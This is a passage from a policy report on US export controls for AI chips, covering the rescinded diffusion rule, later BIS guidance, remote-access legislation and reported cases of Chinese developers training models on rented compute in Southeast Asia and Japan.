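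Companies assemble many AI servers outside the United States, so another exception let private manufacturers hold chips while they built or stored servers for permitted customers. The exporter had to count the chips entering and leaving each factory and update the records at least every six months. These records would have helped investigators trace chips as they passed between several companies.

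### What Washington would have learned

BIS would have collected most of this information from companies with no connection to China. How much it learned would have depended on how those companies got their chips.

| How the buyer got its chips | Limit, in H100s | What BIS would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Allied company buying for a site in an allied country | None | A certification from the owner, once its chips reached about 16,000 |
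| Small order outside Macau and the D:5 countries | 1,700 a year | The buyer's certification within 30 days of shipment, and advance notice of a shipment of about 200 or more |
| Ordinary licence in the middle group | A share of the country's 49,900 to 2027 | The buyer, the purchase order and the total TPP, before shipment |
| National authorisation | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, per company and country | Inventory and customers, twice a year |
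| Universal authorisation | 7% of the company's own compute per middle-group country | Inventory twice a year, and 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site |

The diffusion rule would have given BIS information that no earlier rule had required, even about countries such as Chile, which is under no arms embargo and was never a target of the chip controls. If a Chilean company had ordered 5,000 H100s for a data centre near Santiago, BIS would have known the buyer and the quantity before the chips left the factory. If the company had obtained national authorisation, BIS would also have received a list of its customers every six months.

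With records like these from about 120 countries, officials could have made a rough map of the world's large new clusters. They could have used the formula for training compute to calculate the largest training run each operator could perform. They could also have compared a country's purchases with its known data centres and looked into any surplus.

The map would have shown who owned the chips much better than who used them. Universal operators, which would probably have run the biggest foreign sites, did not have to list their customers, and ordinary licence holders had to do so only if BIS asked. Most chips that left the factory before 2025 would have been missing. Read literally, the reporting clause for authorised operators required a detailed count of installed chips only for sites in the allied countries. This was probably a drafting error, since a separate paragraph required operators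 to report their total compute everywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

BIS would also have learned little about training runs. An inventory every six months does not show that a run has started, and a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports. BIS would have had advance notice only when a provider asked permission to train a covered model. No one had to tell BIS anything about a run below 10²⁶ operations.

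### Objections and replies

The day after the announcement, the research organisation RAND published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, in which Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. Most of the companies that would have had to sell under the controls thought the controls would undermine US leadership instead.

Oracle, which rents out AI chips in many countries, attacked the rule before it was published. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote in early January 2025 that the rule would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and push much of the world towards Chinese technology. Defenders replied that China had few chips to offer, and the evidence from 2025 supports them. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that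 most or all of them would go to customers in China. The rule allotted each of some 120 middle-group countries the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. A buyer who had reached the American limit would have struggled to get an equally large Chinese cluster.

That reply was weaker for later years. A government planning data centres for the next decade would also care about supply in 2028, and a cap would give it a reason to help a second supplier grow. The requirement that authorised operators avoid advanced Chinese equipment could have slowed that growth, but it applied only to companies that wanted authorised status.

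Nvidia objected the day BIS announced the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The second complaint was overstated, because an existing exception covered chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Outside China and the other D:5 countries, sellers could use this exception without notifying BIS, though they would still have had to work out which products qualified.

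The complaint about secrecy was stronger. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule as the product of a broad process across government agencies, but BIS did not publish a draft and asked for comments only after issuing the rule. The docket listed 67 comments when the comment period closed. BIS answered that the four-month delay before companies had to comply would give them time to study the rule and respond.

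In its response, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that the spread of American models abroad is a resource because developers need data from users around the world to improve their products. It also argued that DeepSeek's success showed the American lead was far from secure. The rule allowed companies to offer their models over the internet to users in the middle group, so developers would still have received much of this user data. But a company that wanted to run its models close to those users needed chips in their countries, and the caps treated chips for inference and training alike. As inference took up more of the world's compute, caps on total chips would have become a cruder way to limit frontier training.

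The European Commission objected to the rule's division of the EU. Ten member states were in the allied group and seventeen were not, so Spain could buy without limit while Portugal had a cap. On the day of the announcement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Defenders could answer that a Portuguese company was free to rent from a data centre in Spain for inference or for any training below the threshold, and that few companies needed more than 1,700 H100s of their own. Renting would have met most commercial needs, but that was no reason to treat a cluster in Lisbon as more dangerous than one in Madrid, and the rule would still have put a licence requirement on goods moving inside a single market.

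Governments in the middle group had a similar grievance. Poland, a NATO member and a large buyer of American weapons, protested at being grouped with countries that had no alliance with Washington. Oktay warned in *The US AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to how willing countries were to side with the United States against China. The rule's supporters saw this pressure as its purpose. A government that offered security assurances could double its allocation and help its companies qualify for much more, and Washington would get commitments it had no legal power to impose abroad.

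The bargain was less attractive to the host countries. A Malaysian cloud company with national status would have had to give a foreign government its customer list every six months, including Malaysian customers who had nothing to do with China. It could also have lost that status if either government withdrew from their arrangement. Some countries would surely have accepted these terms to get the chips, but others might have wanted the same information about American data centres, which the rule did not offer.

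A narrower rule, aimed only at Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, would have avoided most of these disputes. The best argument for universal licensing is that a front company in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur looks like any other buyer until somebody checks. If BIS asks for records only when a customer is Chinese, it depends on the seller or the cloud provider to find out that a customer is Chinese. Universal licensing would have given BIS its own list of large buyers to check, but BIS would also have had to supervise thousands of sales that posed no particular risk.

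## May 2025 to mid-2026: the rule is dropped and partial measures take its place

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the AI diffusion rule, two days before exporters had to comply with it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission and to issue a replacement later. It did not mention the records of foreign chips and customers that it would have received under the rule.

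Once the rule was dropped, the Malaysian operator that wanted 60,000 H100s could again buy them without a licence, a cap on quantity or a twice-yearly inventory. Over the next year BIS introduced several narrower measures, mostly aimed at Chinese companies. None required foreign cloud providers to report routinely on their customers.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Until then, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, even though BIS had told its staff to ignore it.

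Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether this was proper. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun to rescind the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO's decision of 12 May, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, which was therefore still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO rejected Commerce's position that the order was a matter of enforcement discretion, because Commerce had suspended the requirements for everyone, which goes further than choosing which violations to pursue first. The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the rule.

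The unfinished repeal also confused sellers about the headquarters test of November 2023, which BIS wanted to keep. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this test into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some sellers asked whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did.

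NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) called this a potential loophole that Commerce had created a year earlier, and reported that the number of chips that had gone through it was unclear. A careful exporter had little excuse for relying on it, since BIS had written in January 2026 that it would normally refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad. But Greenberg Traurig told clients in *Enforcement pause has limits* that the pause was narrower than some in the industry might have assumed, so at least some companies had probably interpreted it too broadly. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that any chips shipped this way could stay in use for the time being, even if they had arrived without a valid licence.

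### Training for Chinese customers

BIS published three pieces of guidance along with the May 2025 announcement. One was a policy statement on training AI models for companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS (2025) updated its earlier opinions on cloud computing by describing three activities that might need a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for such a company
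- turning chips that a provider already has over to this use, as an in-country transfer
- supporting the training as a US person, for example as an American engineer employed by a foreign data centre.

A licence was required only if the company or person also had "knowledge" that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Ordinary commercial training by Chinese companies abroad remained lawful, even on chips they could not have bought. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rented 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian company to train a shopping assistant. The provider would know the customer's identity and headquarters, but it would not need a US licence because nothing about the project pointed to weapons or military intelligence. An American engineer could also help run the servers.

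Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* interpreted the guidance as preparation for more cases based on that standard. BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind". If the customer were a known supplier to Chinese military intelligence, the provider could not protect itself by not asking what the model was for.

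This test is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The same language model can summarise customer complaints or intercepted messages, and the provider cannot tell during training who will use it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including a military intelligence unit. BIS did not say whether that possibility counted as knowledge. It probably did not, since otherwise almost any large language model would have met the test and BIS could have required a licence for all such training. The test also left out most military work. A model for planning army supplies, for instance, would not obviously have qualified as military intelligence.

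The threat of being put on the Entity List probably influenced foreign providers more. BIS warned that it could list a foreign company for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no rule. A Malaysian provider that wanted Nvidia's next generation of chips had to avoid being listed. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that earlier rules and guidance had referred only to US cloud providers, whereas this statement referred specifically to foreign ones.

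### Red flags for chip sellers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave sellers eleven red flags and seven checks to make on new customers and cloud providers. Some red flags suggest a front company, such as a large order going to a home address or virtual office, or a buyer that shares its address with a company on a US blacklist. Another red flag is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it is ordering. The checks include finding out where the customer's ultimate parent company is based and asking the data centre to confirm in writing who will operate there. BIS also recommended site visits or independent auditors.

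BIS treated a customer as suspicious if it had received no advanced chips before October 2022, and it advised sellers to check whether the company was founded after that date. These checks could catch a front company set up in response to the first controls. But many legitimate AI cloud companies also started or grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a seller would have had to clear many honest customers to find a bad one.

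BIS thought data centres that could run at least 10 megawatts of such servers deserved extra scrutiny. That is enough for about 7,800 H100s, not counting the power used for cooling. A training run the size of DeepSeek V3's would take a little over three months on 1,000 H100s, which need 1.3 megawatts, so a developer could have trained a comparable model at a site well below the threshold.

BIS asked for more than the law required when sellers dealt with cloud providers. It suggested that sellers get a written statement from each provider that it was not giving companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to advanced chips for training. The retailer's Malaysian provider could not honestly have signed this, although its business was lawful. Refusing to sign, or failing to confirm that users were not headquartered in China, might be a red flag, and the seller would then have to investigate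 or give up the sale. This may well have discouraged some lawful rental, but sellers kept the paperwork, and BIS would have seen it only if it asked or opened an investigation.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The remaining guidance concerned Chinese-made accelerators. The Commerce Department initially said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS soon issued an updated press release. The version on the BIS website warns only of the risks of using such chips.

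BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that the foreign direct product rule probably covers Chinese accelerators too. If so, sending the design to the factory, or the finished chips back, would have needed a US licence. If nobody had one, General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone who knows of the violation from buying, selling, using or servicing the chips. BIS presumed that this applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to analyse it.

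BIS could do little about Ascend chips inside China, but a data centre in Malaysia that installed them risked penalties, including losing access to American goods. The notice therefore discouraged foreign operators from replacing American chips, which BIS had some power over, with chips from a company it could not supervise.

### H200s for China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. Until then it had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed and larger, faster memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect from 15 January, BIS would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's faster B200 does not.

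The seller had to certify that its exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau were also capped at 50% of what the seller had shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch, measured in aggregate TPP. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s for American use, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The cap would rise with American sales and level off once American customers moved to newer chips.

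Every shipment also had to go through an independent, US-headquartered laboratory, which would test a sample in the United States to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the seller had declared. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to China from third countries, so an H200 made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States first, where American officials could inspect it. Once it left the country, they depended largely on the buyer's promises.

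Those promises also covered remote users. The Chinese buyer's KYC checks had to keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. Ordinary Chinese companies could rent the chips if the application listed them. The buyer and its cloud customers also had to agree not to pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS allowed it. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open model trained on rented H200s, a case BIS did not discuss. BIS said it would routinely confirm the certifications, but it could inspect a data centre in China only if the Chinese government let it.

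The policy had an odd result for the same chip in different places:

| How a Chinese company gets H200s, early 2026 | US treatment | What BIS learns about remote users |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them for a data centre in China | Case-by-case review | A list of intended users, with the application |
| Buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Nothing routine after a refusal |
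| Rents them from a Malaysian company | No licence without knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Nothing routine |

BIS could therefore learn more about who planned to use an H200 in Shanghai than about who was using one in Kuala Lumpur. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring its own permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but this rule did not give BIS a list of cloud customers.

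Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable chips counting towards it. A single cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. But according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters, as of that month the security requirements were holding up shipments, and China might have decided not to go through with the purchases.

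### The replacement that Commerce withdrew

BIS had planned to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and issue "a more streamlined framework", according to the regulatory agenda entry that Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes. On 26 February 2026 a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to the White House office that reviews regulations. Alper and Nellis reported on a document setting out its possible terms:

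| Size of the installation | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Foreign investment in US data centres, or security guarantees |

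The draft would have restored much of the information BIS gave up in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the draft as requiring US approval for exports to anywhere in the world. In some ways it was stricter than Biden's rule, which had generous exceptions for allied buyers and small orders. The clustering software resembled a hardware limit that BIS asked companies in 2023 to propose. Unlike Biden's rule, the draft did not cover model weights.

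Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the think tank Institute for Progress, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help curb chip diversion to China. He also thought its licence requirements were too broad, and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. The investment condition gives that worry some support, because BIS can't learn who uses the chips abroad from a foreign government's spending on American data centres. The site visits and government assurances had a much clearer connection to oversight.

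Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine American dominance in AI with national security. Earlier that month, Commerce had said it was discussing how to formalise the approach in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Such agreements can set strict conditions on particular buyers, but they do not cover countries that have not negotiated one.

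### The Remote Access Security Act

Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to give BIS direct authority over remote use. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2024. According to the action history in Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, the House passed the bill by voice vote on 9 September and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It expired there when that Congress ended in January 2025.

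The bill's rationale was that existing law let the government control exports of chips but not remote access to them, as Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) explains. Lawler's new version, introduced in April 2025, would fill this gap by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed in January 2026, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

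The bill would let BIS write rules for remote access, require licences for it and penalise anyone who provides it without a licence. It would not itself ban any rental. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

With this power, BIS could regulate the Chinese retailer's use of H100s in Malaysia even if the chips had arrived years earlier with no licence conditions, and it would not have to prove a link to military intelligence. The bill would also cover a Chinese customer of a data centre in Virginia, where no chip ever leaves the country. BIS could already do some of this by attaching conditions to new licences, or by treating a change in the use of installed chips as an in-country transfer. But the transfer argument is open to challenge when the provider keeps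 the chips and only sells time on them, and the bill would settle that question. To enforce the rules, BIS would still need to find out about the rental and have some leverage over a foreign provider that ignored them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act 51–0, according to Congressman Lawler's office. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before. McCormick and Wyden argued that the 2018 law "does not explicitly address remote access", in the words of Senator McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

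One objection to the bill is its breadth. "Foreign person" includes a French hospital as well as a Chinese AI laboratory, and the definition covers even negligent access, although criminal cases would still require the existing standard of intent. The bill's effect would therefore depend on how narrowly BIS wrote its rules. If BIS imposed a blanket ban, Egan and Heim's 2023 warning about lost American business would apply. The case for the bill is stronger if BIS uses it to require reports or to stop particular training runs.

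Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed the House bill's last action as its arrival in the Senate on 13 January, and the Act appears to have still been there in December. Some members were also trying to restrict chip exports through other legislation, including the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after sale, and the annual defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) opposed using the defence bill in this way and argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. By the time his article appeared on 17 November, BIS had filed its own rule on remote access, based on the end use of the chips.

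## Chinese developers training in foreign data centres, 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies were already training AI models on rented Nvidia chips abroad when BIS wrote its remote-access rule. Press reports from 2025 and 2026 name Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and some smaller developers. Most of the reported cases are in Southeast Asia, although the largest deal with a known number of chips is with a Japanese provider. One reported deal was big enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, and only a few give a number of chips. They are good evidence of how the arrangements work, but the total amount of computing power rented is much harder to establish.

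### How an offshore lease works

Typically, a Chinese developer rents servers from one company, and another company owns the building that houses them. One company may own both the servers and the building.

The server owner buys the chips. It may be a cloud company, but it can also be an investment fund. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, an investigation for the Wall Street Journal, describe a fund of this kind, into which a Malaysian investor put $5 million in January 2025. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and had them installed in a Malaysian data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were all outside the country groups that needed a US licence, until the November 2026 rule added them. (BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement.)

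The building's owner supplies space, power and cooling. If the chips had arrived lawfully, US rules asked nothing more of it.

The Chinese company then signs a lease for a data centre whose owner and operator are typically not Chinese, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report of November 2025 carried by The Irish Times. This matters because the headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips, and a tenant received none. The lease therefore needed no licence unless the provider knew that the model was for weapons or military intelligence.

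Leasing chips can differ very little from owning them in practice. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new compute on five- to seven-year contracts. A developer with sole use of 2,000 chips for that long can do most of what an owner can, but cannot move or sell the chips.

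In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia to take data to the chips their company was renting. Each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase, and the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Huang and Lin write that sending so much data over the internet could have taken months. An ordinary business connection of 100 megabits per second would take 74 days. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once they had left.

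Chinese rules restricted the movement of data more tightly than US export rules, which did not cover a Chinese company's own spreadsheets and videos. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies may not take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models with a Chinese client's records inside China.

After the training run, the four engineers returned home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. They could probably have sent these over the network, since 500 gigabytes take about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. The only US control on model weights that might have applied was in the diffusion rule, which BIS was not enforcing and which covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that a company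 in China can't import the chips but can export its data, train the model abroad and import the result.

The diffusion rule did not restrict most rentals, so the Financial Times overstated the rule's effect when it attributed the legality of these leases to the Trump administration's decision to scrap it. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Huang and Lin that the security conditions on foreign buyers could have included a ban on Chinese users. BIS would have had to add that ban to the conditions.

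### The reported cases

The Financial Times report is the main evidence on the largest companies. Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba, which makes the freely downloadable Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were among the groups training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. They said that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. Chinese demand had driven a boom in data-centre clusters in Singapore and Malaysia, and a Singapore-based operator called the business "all legally compliant". Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance commented. The report supports the claim that the two companies trained abroad, but it doesn't give the number of chips or identify which models were trained where, so it can't be used to estimate how much training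 took place.

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. This is a slightly stronger claim than the Financial Times made, and Tan offers no separate evidence for it.

In the hard-drive case, a developer that Huang and Lin do not name had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or some 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Huang and Lin spoke to people involved in the trips and read the company register in Kuala Lumpur. They also report that a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a data centre in Malaysia had set aside for an American cloud company.

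Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. This suggests that demand extended beyond consumer technology companies, though seeking access is weaker evidence than getting it.

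| Developer | Place | Reported hardware | Most it could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia, including Singapore and Malaysia | No figure | Unknown |
| Unnamed Chinese developer | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations, if H100s |
| Unnamed Beijing company | Malaysia | 200 servers | 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, if H100s |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, at B200 speed |
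| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations |

DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models in China, people with knowledge of the company told the Financial Times in November 2025. They said it used a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips acquired before the US bans took effect. It was also working on the next generation of Chinese AI chips with Huawei, which had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou. This account also relies on unnamed sources, and it predates DeepSeek's 2026 models. If it is right, customer checks at foreign data centres would have revealed nothing about one of China's best-known developers. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which any of the rented clusters in the table could easily have handled.

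Many Chinese companies may have had less choice, because few had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips and most still preferred them for training, though they were moving inference to Chinese chips. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling Nvidia chips had become harder by mid-2025, partly because of US pressure, and that this was pushing companies to rent abroad. The shift probably helped compute oversight, since a lease at least involves a contract and an accountable provider.

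### What 15,000 B200s could train

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which corresponds to 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. For the Tencent deal, the formula for training compute gives:

15,000 chips × 2,250 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 32 times the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Tencent could train a model that uses 210 billion parameters for each token on 83 trillion tokens, with both numbers between five and six times V3's. Tencent might struggle to find that much good data, in which case it could make the model larger or use the remaining compute for later stages of training.

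The calculation assumes that all the chips sit in one cluster, which Tan's account does not confirm. Three separate sites of 5,000 chips would each manage only a third as much. Tencent may also want the chips for serving customers. The result is the largest training run the deal could support, and it does not show that Tencent has attempted one.

The total is also almost exactly at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that both Executive Order 14110 and the diffusion rule used. A run on this cluster would pass that threshold on its 86th day, so a developer could stay below it by stopping a few days early and lose very little training compute.

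At 40% utilisation, INF Tech's smaller cluster of 2,300 Blackwell chips could repeat DeepSeek's entire V3 training run in about 18 days. V3 was one of the strongest open models in the world when it was released in December 2024. Tan reports an argument that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones, which is fair if a new frontier model needs 100,000 chips or more. A cluster of this size still matters to a government worried about what a model can do, and it will matter more as training methods improve.

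### How much compute Chinese firms use abroad

The cases with chip counts add up to about 21,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 43,000 H100s in computing power if the two Malaysian clusters used H100s. This total excludes Alibaba and ByteDance, which are probably among the biggest tenants, and every lease that journalists have not found. The true figure is likely much higher.

Estimates based on the whole region's capacity overstate Chinese use because they include everyone else's computing. In June 2025 the property company Jones Lang LaSalle put data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2,000 megawatts, as much as London and Frankfurt combined. That would power nearly 1.6 million H100 chips if all of it went to H100 servers and none to cooling. But most of this capacity serves ordinary websites and businesses, many of them Western, and Jones Lang LaSalle's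 figure does not break out the Chinese share.

Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to figures from Taiwan's trade administration that Huang and Lin cite. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) take an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit as a sign that a shipment consists largely of AI servers. At those prices, $3.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 78,000 chips in eight-chip servers. But some of the imports were not AI chips, and some of the AI chips went to Western cloud companies or left Malaysia.

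SemiAnalysis also found that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's short summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $80,000 per B200 implied by Tencent's deal, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s. This conversion is very rough because contracts vary in length and the rule also disrupted chip sales unrelated to Chinese tenants. The total also covers plans as well as clusters already running. Nanos and colleagues give a larger figure, 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, but it counts chips that ended up inside China, and their trade data leave out chips that Malaysian companies rent to remote users.

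All of this evidence is consistent with a total in the low hundreds of thousands of chips, or with one several times smaller. A better estimate would require providers to report their customers.

### Who could see a run

The Malaysian hard-drive case shows how much the people closest to a training run can know without any government hearing of it.

The data centre's operator knew that its tenant was Chinese. It had first served the developer in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began auditing chip users more strictly, the operator asked the developer to switch to a Malaysian company, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The operator also knew how many servers the developer used and for how long, so it could have calculated an upper limit on the computing power used in the training run. Tan notes that cloud providers have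 the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say they do not, partly for privacy.

Proposals for know-your-customer checks mostly assume that the provider is willing to monitor its customers, though a dishonest customer may deceive it. In this case, the provider helped the customer look less Chinese. It risked losing a tenant for 300 servers and had no duty to tell anyone the truth about that tenant. A reporting rule would need either penalties large enough to outweigh the provider's interest in keeping such a tenant or audits by someone other than the provider.

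The Malaysian government had less information. Its company register listed the new tenant's three directors, all Malaysian citizens, and its parent, an offshore holding company, but did not mention China. To avoid suspicion at customs, the engineers had split the drives among four suitcases, having carried them in a single piece of luggage the year before. About 300 H100 servers draw only 3 megawatts, so the electricity bill would not have stood out. After the Wall Street Journal published its story, the Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It had the power to send inspectors into any data centre in the country, but it apparently had no list of tenants that it could have used to check the reports immediately.

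Malaysia was not unusual in this. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* points out that the AI guidelines of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are voluntary and that its members were only beginning to consider rules for data centres. CSIS also writes that the engineers "smuggled" the hard drives but identifies no law they broke.

The United States had even less information. It had licensed none of these sales to Malaysia, so it had no record of the buyer, and layers of intermediaries usually separate Nvidia from the Chinese user. Huang and Lin observe that these layers make it unclear whether anyone is breaking US rules. Nvidia's audits might have found something, but Nvidia had no routine duty to share the results with BIS.

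The US government can see more of what cloud customers do when the provider is American. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad, and suggests that leaving rental unregulated may help intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers can do. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating Chinese customers on American clouds, but it is weaker in the reported cases, where the providers were mostly local companies. Tan thinks Chinese developers probably prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States because of this surveillance.

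### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot did this with comparatively little computing power. US chip controls were supposed to keep Chinese developers well behind. Either a company could now build a near-frontier model with much less compute, or Moonshot had more compute than it appeared to have.

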